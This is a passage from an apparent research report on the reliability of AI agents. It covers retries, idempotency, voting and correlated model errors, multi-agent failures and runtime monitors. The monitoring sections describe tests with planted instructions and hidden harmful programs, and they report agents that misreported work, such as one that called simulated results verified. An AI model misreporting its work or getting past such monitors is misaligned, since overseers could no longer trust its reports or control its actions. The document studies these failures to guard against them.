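Some safeguards made matters worse. When the harness retried failed calls without telling the model, the share of attempts in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Read-back checks could also give agents false confidence. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could look up but not protect with a key. They duplicated 13% of the actions that they had no way to check, because they usually asked a human operator about them. Another safeguard came with a notice that it would check before any retry. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often,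 and its duplication rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

An agent can instead wait before it checks. When late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of attempts. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded in only 84% of attempts, and attempts took 50 minutes on average. When the harness attached keys automatically, agents succeeded in 94% of attempts and took a minute and a half.

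Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool, that checks whether an action took effect before allowing a retry. They ran one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% of runs on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. It also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%.

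The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li's results suggest that strong models would often have checked if they hadn't been told not to. The paper also describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its figures show that two of the six reductions could be due to chance.

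In a separate run on the customer task, agents that checked and never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for those that retried without checking. The gap between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but each retry could create a duplicate.

An agent can avoid repeating an action and still not know whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded tool calls while injecting faults such as crashes. With the full set of safeguards, there were no repeated actions in 200 trials, compared with 117 in each of the simpler versions. Xu then kept the keys but removed the step that compares the agent's records with the service's. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the agent crashed after acting, its records couldn't show whether the action had happened.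 In the payment example, the customer would pay once, but the shop might still list the order as unpaid.

With this protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards. It also marked an action as finished only after saving evidence, so when Xu made that step fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved.

### Matching the repair to the fault

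Retrying helps with a temporary outage, but it won't correct a malformed argument or update an old document. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a program that infers the type of fault from the error and chooses a repair. For example, it retries a call that timed out, corrects arguments that a tool rejected, and fetches new documents if the old ones are out of date.

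They compared this targeted recovery with other policies on 100 invented tasks, such as looking up orders and resolving contradictory evidence. They injected seven kinds of fault, at rates of up to 50% per step. In a separate test, they allowed each policy a single recovery attempt.

| Policy | Success in the main test | Calls per task in the main test | Success with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
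| No recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 | not tested |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 2.24 | 85.3% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 3.63 | 88.2% |
| Targeted recovery | 98.8% | 3.25 | 94.0% |

Targeted recovery helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With five attempts, all three recovery policies succeeded at least 99% of the time. Targeted recovery also had a larger advantage over retrying in runs with outdated information (100% vs. 73.1% success) than after timeouts (79.3% vs. 62.9%).

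The main test used no live language model, and the researchers chose closely matching faults and repairs. In 90 runs with a live model, every recovery policy completed every task. The results therefore show that targeted recovery can work better, but not how much it would improve a working agent.

Babu and Agrawal also made tools return wrong but plausible values. These values produced no error to trigger the recovery policies, and 13% to 18% of the answers were silent failures. A verifier that checked the results reduced this to zero, but real verifiers will miss some errors. The verifier also raised the number of calls per task from 1.74 to 3.12. For faults that produced an error message, removing the verifier reduced calls per task by one and left the success rate unchanged at 99.3%.

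These repairs are safest for lookups. For purchases and other actions an agent can't undo, Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks and possibly a person's confirmation.

### Fixed programs in place of model steps

Developers can also remove some of the model's opportunities to make mistakes. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues did this for an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms on outbound warehouse docks (*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, 2026). The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a robot's error rate is above a limit. Originally, the main agent passed each question to a sub-agent, which wrote new code to fetch and analyse the data. In the most complex cases, this took more than 100 model turns.

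For each decision point, the researchers had a stronger model write a deterministic tool in advance (one that always gives the same output for the same input). The model saw examples of real queries and their results, tested its code on cases with known answers, and revised it up to three times. Of the 44 tools, 42 were right on every case in a separate test. If a tool fails, the agent can still write code instead.

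On 1,500 historical alarms, the tools reduced the agent's error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. They stopped sub-agents from using a similar but wrong measurement and from misreporting correct conclusions.

The tools probably caused the improvement, rather than the different training that the agents with tools had also received. With its tools switched off, the retrained Qwen agent had an accuracy of 96.9%, about the same as the original agent's 97.2%.

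In this case, the more reliable design was also faster. The median time per alarm fell by 42%, and the agent wrote 58% less text. Making the whole set of tools took about 800,000 tokens, which Amazon had to pay for only once.

A fixed tool is less flexible, so it suits a procedure that people repeat often and have written down clearly. Almost all the remaining errors in tool-making came from four decision points where the instructions were ambiguous or the examples left out unusual cases. After the researchers clarified the instructions and added examples, the share of tools that passed every test rose from 94.5% to 99.9%. A fixed tool can also fail when the data changes. One source switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75, and a tool that expects percentages would misjudge every value in the new format. A monitoring agent detected the change in the tool's logs.

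### Naming the item in every call

Each of Amazon's tools receives the warehouse and the time in every call. Other tools depend on hidden state, which an earlier call set and the current call doesn't mention. The tools in the welding test worked this way, and GPT-4.1 often lost track of which weld it had loaded. If each call names its item, the order of the calls matters less, and a reader of the trace can see which item each result belongs to.

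Interfaces can use the same approach for long jobs by giving each job a permanent identifier, which the agent can use to check on the job after an interruption. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, compared interfaces with and without such features, keeping the task, model and fault the same. In 72 pairs of interrupted runs, the agent always recovered if it could resume the job by its identifier, and never if it couldn't. Because Wang designed the interruptions to make this feature matter, the result shows that it works but not how often an agent needs it.

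A call can also specify which version of a record the agent read, so that the tool rejects the change if someone else has edited the record since. In Wang's tests with outdated records and withdrawn permissions, stronger rules of this kind reduced the rate of unsafe changes by 50 percentage points.

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, adopted self-contained requests and permanent identifiers for long tasks. Wang points out that whether an action is safe to repeat still depends on the individual tool.

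Explicit names also make a new error possible, because the model can copy the wrong one. A tool can reject an order number that doesn't exist, but not a real one that belongs to somebody else. GPT-5.6 Luna made a similar mistake when it chose the wrong key.

### Correct calls, wrong plan

None of these designs can detect whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. If the agent charges the wrong customer, an idempotency key only prevents a duplicate charge, and a read-back check only confirms that the charge went through.

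Zhang argues that no check inside a data system can establish that a query matches what the user meant. A user who asks which accounts were linked "during March" may mean links that existed in March or links recorded in March. Both queries can run without errors and give different answers, so the agent has to ask the user which one they meant if the difference matters.

Even when the request is clear, an agent can read the facts correctly and choose the wrong action. Zhang cites a study of models choosing between fixed options, in which most wrong actions followed a correct reading. For decisions that the facts fully determined, the researchers had a program apply the rules to the model's reading, and 96% to 100% of the resulting actions were right. A shop could do the same with its refund policy if it can write the whole policy as explicit rules.

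## Do extra agents and voting make a system more reliable?

Developers also try to reduce failures by running several agents on the same task and taking the majority's answer, or by dividing the work among a team. Voting can correct one agent's mistake, but only if most of the other agents don't make it too.

### Three voters

Suppose a shop runs three copies of its refund agent on every request, and each copy makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. A copy can only grant or refuse the refund, so the majority is wrong whenever at least two copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

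(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and nine copies would cut it to 0.09%. Voting helps only if each copy is right more than half the time. If each of three copies were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 35% of the time.

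The copies' errors may also have a shared cause. In an earlier example, the shop left an outdated returns page among its policy documents. Every copy that relies on that page will refuse the same valid refunds, which is a common-cause failure. Suppose shared causes like this make all three copies wrong on 5% of requests, which accounts for half of each copy's errors. Each copy must then be wrong independently on 5.26% of the remaining requests to keep its total error rate at 10%. The chance that the majority is wrong becomes

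0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 5.8%

The vote removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. With nine copies, the error rate would be 5.0%, and adding more copies could not bring it below that.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this problem in conventional software in 1986, when they tested programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, which cast doubt on the practice of running several versions and letting them vote.

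### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A shop could use three different models instead of three copies of one. How much this helps depends on the error rates of each pair of models, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models always fail together.

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

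In the example with shared causes, any two copies are both wrong on 5.3% of requests instead of 1%, a correlation of 0.47. Errors from different models can be almost as correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of standard test questions, and 0.38 on a harder set.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent voters a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes among k voters:

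k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would have to know in advance which model was best. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

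Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Such agreement weakens voting because two wrong voters can outvote a correct one only if they agree. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Voting may therefore be less able to correct the mistakes better models make, although they make fewer.

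Some of this agreement comes from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong according to the answer key. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Choosing models from different families doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen under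 the formula because a partner whose errors are less correlated may also make more of them.

Without an answer key, errors shared by two models look just like correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues detected some of these errors by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger, they must share an error. The check can't detect an error when both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

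The correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't fully determine how accurate a vote can be. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets ten wrong, and each pair gets two of the same questions wrong. If all three pairs share the same two questions, the majority is wrong on two. If each pair shares a different two, the majority is wrong on six, but at least one model is right on every question, so a program that could always pick the right model would score 100%.

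Chen used the share of questions that every model gets wrong to calculate the highest possible accuracy for any such selection. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave wrong answers, so no method that chose one of their answers could have scored more than 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of the problems. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

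This limit is hard to approach in practice. In the test of 15 models on standard questions, the best model scored 92.3%, and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and none did meaningfully better than always using the best model. However, a group of different models did outperform repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

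### A million steps without an error

Voting worked much better in an experiment that applied it to every step of a task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error, p^N, would be practically zero.

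The researchers had a separate model call handle each move:

1. The harness gives the model the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards a response that is too long or doesn't follow the required format.
3. It collects more responses until one answer has k votes more than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

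To see how much the lead of k votes helps, suppose that each response is right with probability p and that all the wrong responses give the same answer. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes, and any particular sequence of those votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The winning sequence for the right answer is therefore (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. This gives

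chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If the steps are also independent, the chance of completing all s steps is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Accuracy of one response | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
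| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small increase in k, the lead in votes an answer needs to win, can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, because each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

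Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini and set k to 3. The model is small and isn't classed as a reasoning model, although it wrote out its working before giving each move. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Discarding bad responses also helped, because it removed some of the errors that responses shared. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In its longest responses, the model often reasoned in circles after an early mistake. Such responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. But when the researchers kept them and repaired their formatting, the first two responses were both wrong on many more steps than expected if errors were independent.

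At step 10,241, some responses still shared an error, and the system needed 18 votes to settle on the right answer. The position lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in these responses the model misread one peg's list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and so moved the wrong disk. The two wrong answers shown in the paper gave different resulting positions, so the harness counted them as separate answers.

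### What made the voting work

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan or divide up the task. The position of the disks was all the next call needed, so the harness could leave out the rest of the history. This kept long histories from making later steps harder.

Each step also had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so the harness could count identical answers as votes. The researchers could calculate those answers in advance, and they used them to measure the model's error rate on sample steps and choose k, but not to decide the votes. In two runs on the same 10,000 sample steps, the model got no step wrong both times, which suggested that repeated responses were independent enough for voting.

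The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If the model were right only 40% of the time on one step and always made the same mistake otherwise, voting with k = 3 would lower its chance of getting that step right to 23%. One such step would probably make the whole task fail, even if the other million steps were correct.

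A refund agent can't easily meet these conditions. It can word a message to a customer in many acceptable ways, so two good answers may not match. It can't plan every step in advance, because the customer's reply may change the next step. And voting can't correct an outdated policy that every copy has read. If a procedure meets all the conditions, a fixed program may do the job better. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task.

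In another version, agents divided up the task themselves and voted on each division. With enough votes, this version solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is preliminary evidence that the method can work when nobody supplies the steps, although the test only covered problems with a single right answer.

### When a team does better than one agent

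In most multi-agent systems, the agents have different jobs rather than voting on the same step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The expanded 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and task set, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the systems had the same tools and instructions and a similar total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The agents in a team therefore had to split a budget that a single agent had to itself.

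| Architecture | How the agents work together | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | One agent assigns work and checks the results | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
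| Hybrid | A central agent directs the others, who also exchange some messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, then, the teams that communicated did about as well as one agent. The averages hide large differences between the six sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
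| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all three steps in turn, and its searches were narrower and shallower.

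The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each action depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two roles were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one call and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about them.

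Extra agents also tended to help less when a single agent already did well. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, and this pattern held up best in their statistical checks. However, the centralised team did worse on the command-line tasks even though a single agent solved only 34% of them. The results for command-line work and software repair are imprecise because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

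Mixing models didn't reliably improve the teams. In 13 trials on web research, centralised teams of mixed models averaged 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

### What a factor of 17.2 means

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors can't be multiples of the task failure rate, because a single agent failed 53% of tasks and twice that would be more than 100%.

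The paper defines two kinds of factor. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim, Gu and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates in the first table give 0.98 to 1.18. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the traces and describe as measuring the extra work caused by coordination failures.

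That description doesn't fit the independent agents well. They have the highest factor but never coordinate, and the paper records no coordination failures for them. The trace-level factor also had no significant effect by itself when the researchers used it to help predict success. The task-level factor is therefore the better guide for a developer who wants to know how often a team will fail.

The independent agents' low success is also weak evidence about voting, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare them or choose a majority. One agent's mistake could therefore go straight into the final result. In the centralised teams, the agent in charge could catch some of these mistakes before combining the results.

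### Failures that come from teamwork

A team can fail in ways that a single agent can't. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classify these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The resulting dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

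MAST has three groups of failures, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also used to study teams that adapt their own structure:

- System design: an agent departs from its task or role, for example, or the team has no clear rule for when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent ignores what another has told it, the conversation restarts, or the team drifts away from its task.
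- Verification: the team checks its work badly or not at all.

Failures of design and verification can also occur with a single agent, which may misread its task or skip a check, but misalignment usually arises between agents. In the refund example, one agent might find the current returns policy and report it to a second agent, which ignores the message and follows the old policy. Both agents could pass their separate tests, because the fault arises when one hands its work to the other.

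A label describes what went wrong in a trace, but it doesn't prove that fixing the problem would have made the attempt succeed. Labeling can also miss many failures. *MASIF* (2026) took 1,048 of the MAST traces, added 780 new ones and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for what the paper calls implicit failures in the agents' work. The model found 383 of them in 165 attempts by one system and only one in 42 attempts by another, so the problems depend heavily on the system and its tasks. Two people checked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed.

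The categories of failure also change when agents belong to different owners and can't see each other's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared its own list of failures in such teams with MAST. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't occur if each agent keeps its own. Others, such as an agent failing to ask for clarification, get worse. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

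Communication between agents can destroy the independence that makes voting useful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, a minority of the agents abandoned the right view after the others criticised it. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A developer who wants independent votes should therefore collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

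## How many failures can monitoring stop?

Voting compares the answers of several agents, whereas a monitor checks the work of one. Monitoring prevents a failure only if the monitor detects the error, the response comes in time, and the error's effect is undone. Suppose a refund agent starts to send $60 to the wrong customer. If the monitor detects the error the next morning, the money has already gone. If it detects the error immediately but only adds a warning to the agent's input, the agent may continue anyway. If the response comes after the payment, somebody still has to recover the $60.

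A test on recorded errors measures only how often the monitor detects them. To prevent a failure, the response must also come in time and undo the damage. If each of these three steps works 80% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, monitoring prevents 0.8³, or 51%, of the failures. The monitor's detection rate is therefore another component accuracy.

### Fewer silent failures, more unsuccessful attempts

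A monitor can increase the number of unsuccessful attempts. In this invented example, an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and fails silently on 100 of them. The monitor catches 80 of those failures, and the agent repairs 40 of them. The monitor also stops 45 (5%) of the 900 good attempts. Staff take over every attempt that stops.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
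| Correct refund decision | 900 | 895 |
| Silent failure | 100 | 20 |
| Stopped because of a real error | 0 | 40 |
| Stopped although nothing was wrong | 0 | 45 |

The monitor cuts silent failures from 10% to 2% of attempts. But unsuccessful attempts rise from 10% to 10.5%, because out of 1,000 attempts the monitor stops 45 that would have succeeded and rescues only 40 that would have failed.

The monitor removes 80 silent failures and adds 85 stopped attempts, so it saves money if a silent failure costs at least 6% more than a stopped attempt (leaving out the cost of running the monitor). Refunds easily meet this condition, since a wrong payment might cost the shop $60, while a member of staff can finish a stopped request for perhaps $5. The monitor isn't worth using if nobody is available to take over stopped attempts, or if a delay does much more harm than a wrong result.

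The same monitor is harder to justify for a more reliable agent. If the agent failed on only 10 of the 1,000 requests, the monitor would remove eight silent failures and add about 54 stopped attempts. The share of unsuccessful attempts would rise from 1% to about 5.6%, so the monitor would be worthwhile only if a silent failure did nearly seven times as much harm as a stopped attempt.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a general formula. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the monitor, r the share of failing attempts that the monitor turns into successes, and d the share of good attempts that it ruins. Then

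change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the monitor raises the success rate only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In the refund example, r is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and d is 0.05, so the agent would have to fail more than 11% of the time.

If a monitor detected every failure but the agent still repaired only half of them, 9.5% of attempts would be unsuccessful. Halving the false alarms instead would bring the figure down to about 8.3%, and raising only the repair rate, from half to three quarters, would bring it down to 8.5%.

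### When the interruption does the damage

Vasudev and colleagues built a monitor to predict when an agent would fail. They trained a small language model on 7,636 steps from earlier attempts, each labelled with the attempt's outcome. On new tasks, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94. This is the chance that it rates a failing case as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the monitor predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

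On questions that required several searches, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. An agent using GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the best version of the same monitor. The two agents differed mainly in how often they recovered after an intervention, which was 25% of the time for GLM-4.7 and 12% for MiniMax-M2.1. A monitor 23 times larger predicted failure no better, and the researchers estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points.

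The monitor did help on a set of simulated household tasks that the agents nearly always failed, raising Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. In an earlier trial on 50 of those tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the monitor to help, and it failed about 89% of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial like this before switching a monitor on. It works less well for reliable agents, because an agent that fails 10% of the time will fail only about five times in 50 tasks, too few to estimate r. Chance also inflates both r and d, since some tasks would change outcome on a rerun even without a monitor. The overall change in success doesn't have this bias. All three agents used models that are now old, and newer ones may respond better to correction.

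### Warnings that nobody used

Agents often have the information they need to notice an error. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems that were answering questions or writing programs. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually an agent received it as input and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

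An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). There was a response in 34 runs, including some without a flag, but none fully removed the error. Typically, the agent in charge noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

The study found that no response removed the error, but it included only failed runs. A run in which the agents repaired their mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. To measure how often agents repair errors, researchers would need to study successful runs as well.

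Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each trace and filling in 38 fields. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations of the same fields, but for 88 of the runs they compared Claude's answers with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude had looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, so its step could differ from the human one. The two were the same in 45% of runs and within one step of each other in 59%. Claude's step came later in 11 runs, which the researchers checked by hand. This comparison supports the locations of the errors but doesn't test the 72% or the 88%. Claude also knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictory evidence easier to recognise than it would be during the run.

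A text search, not Claude, found the content-filter crashes described earlier, which ended 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system. The harness received an explicit error message each time, but in 25 of the runs it still issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed the agent in charge for four of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. A monitor that checked only the agents' work could also have wrongly blamed an agent. A simple rule requiring the harness to report a failed call instead of answering would have made all 25 failures visible.

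### Finding the step that went wrong

A response that leaves the original mistake in place is likely to fail again, so the monitor should also find where the error began. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models do this. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or wrong. Two experts labelled each trace separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. If an agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong.

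The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. But it correctly identified the first error, or reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of the traces. A model can recognise many of the later wrong steps and still miss the one that caused them. The models also tended to label wrong and neutral steps as correct, so a monitor built from one of them would miss some mistakes.

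Newer models still have trouble finding the decisive mistake in a failed trace. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task with 126 failed traces from the public collection that Wang and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 chose the same step as the human annotators in 45% of the traces, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%, compared with 12% for picking steps at random. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some evidence. Some answers marked wrong may also be reasonable, because people can disagree about which mistake was decisive.

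The decisive step is harder to find in longer traces. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, found it in 46.0% of those shorter traces but in only 29.1% of the Magentic-One traces. The second figure is difficult to interpret because 25 of the 58 Magentic-One answers came from the harness. Better records also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which models located errors up to 76.5% better with full traces, including the agents' inputs, than with only the outputs.

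All of these tests used finished traces, but a monitor has to notice an error while the agent is still working. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 660 customer-service attempts from τ-bench, giving detectors the first quarter, half, three quarters and then all of each trace. Even with the complete trace, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70, which the researchers had set as the minimum for a useful warning. The detectors relied on features such as the number of steps and the links between them, so a language model that read the shop's policy might do better.

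On software tasks, some detectors scored above 0.70 after a quarter of the trace. However, failed attempts at those tasks tended to be shorter, so the detectors could partly predict failure from length alone. There is also no way to identify the quarter mark during a live attempt, because its total length is not yet known.

A check can also look for the wrong thing, like the health checks that passed for 11 days while a retriever returned irrelevant documents.

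### Acting before the damage is permanent

The safest time to respond is before an action takes effect, but its effects can be hard to predict. A coding agent might propose the command "make clean && make", which usually deletes old build files and builds the program again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in some projects that may include the source code. A monitor that checks only the command can't determine whether the source code will be deleted.

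Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a monitor called CAPER that gets around this problem by running the command first:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command there, withholds the output from the agent, and records changed files, attempted network connections and any reading of passwords or keys.
3. A language model compares these effects with the user's request.
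4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

On 682 programming tasks designed to tempt agents into doing harm, 6.7% of attempts with CAPER ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. In a second test, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a program the agent had to run. CAPER let harm through in 7.8% of these tasks, and the other systems in at least 35.3%. CAPER also wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless program. Only 174 of the 682 tasks concern an agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request. The rest involve planted instructions or dangerous requests, so the results are a rough guide to ordinary errors.

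CAPER can undo changes to files but not an email or a payment, so it runs commands with the network switched off. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse, actions it can only compensate for, and actions that are irreversible. Restoring a deleted file reverses the deletion, refunding a mistaken charge compensates for it, and a message can't be undone once a customer has read it.

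Sah and colleagues also measured how much worse agents do at recovering than at the task itself. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault in which an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. The agents completed 84% of the tasks in the normal runs. With the fault, they completed only 47% of the tasks they had completed without it. The main experiment used two small Llama models, but the commercial models they added later showed a similar gap.

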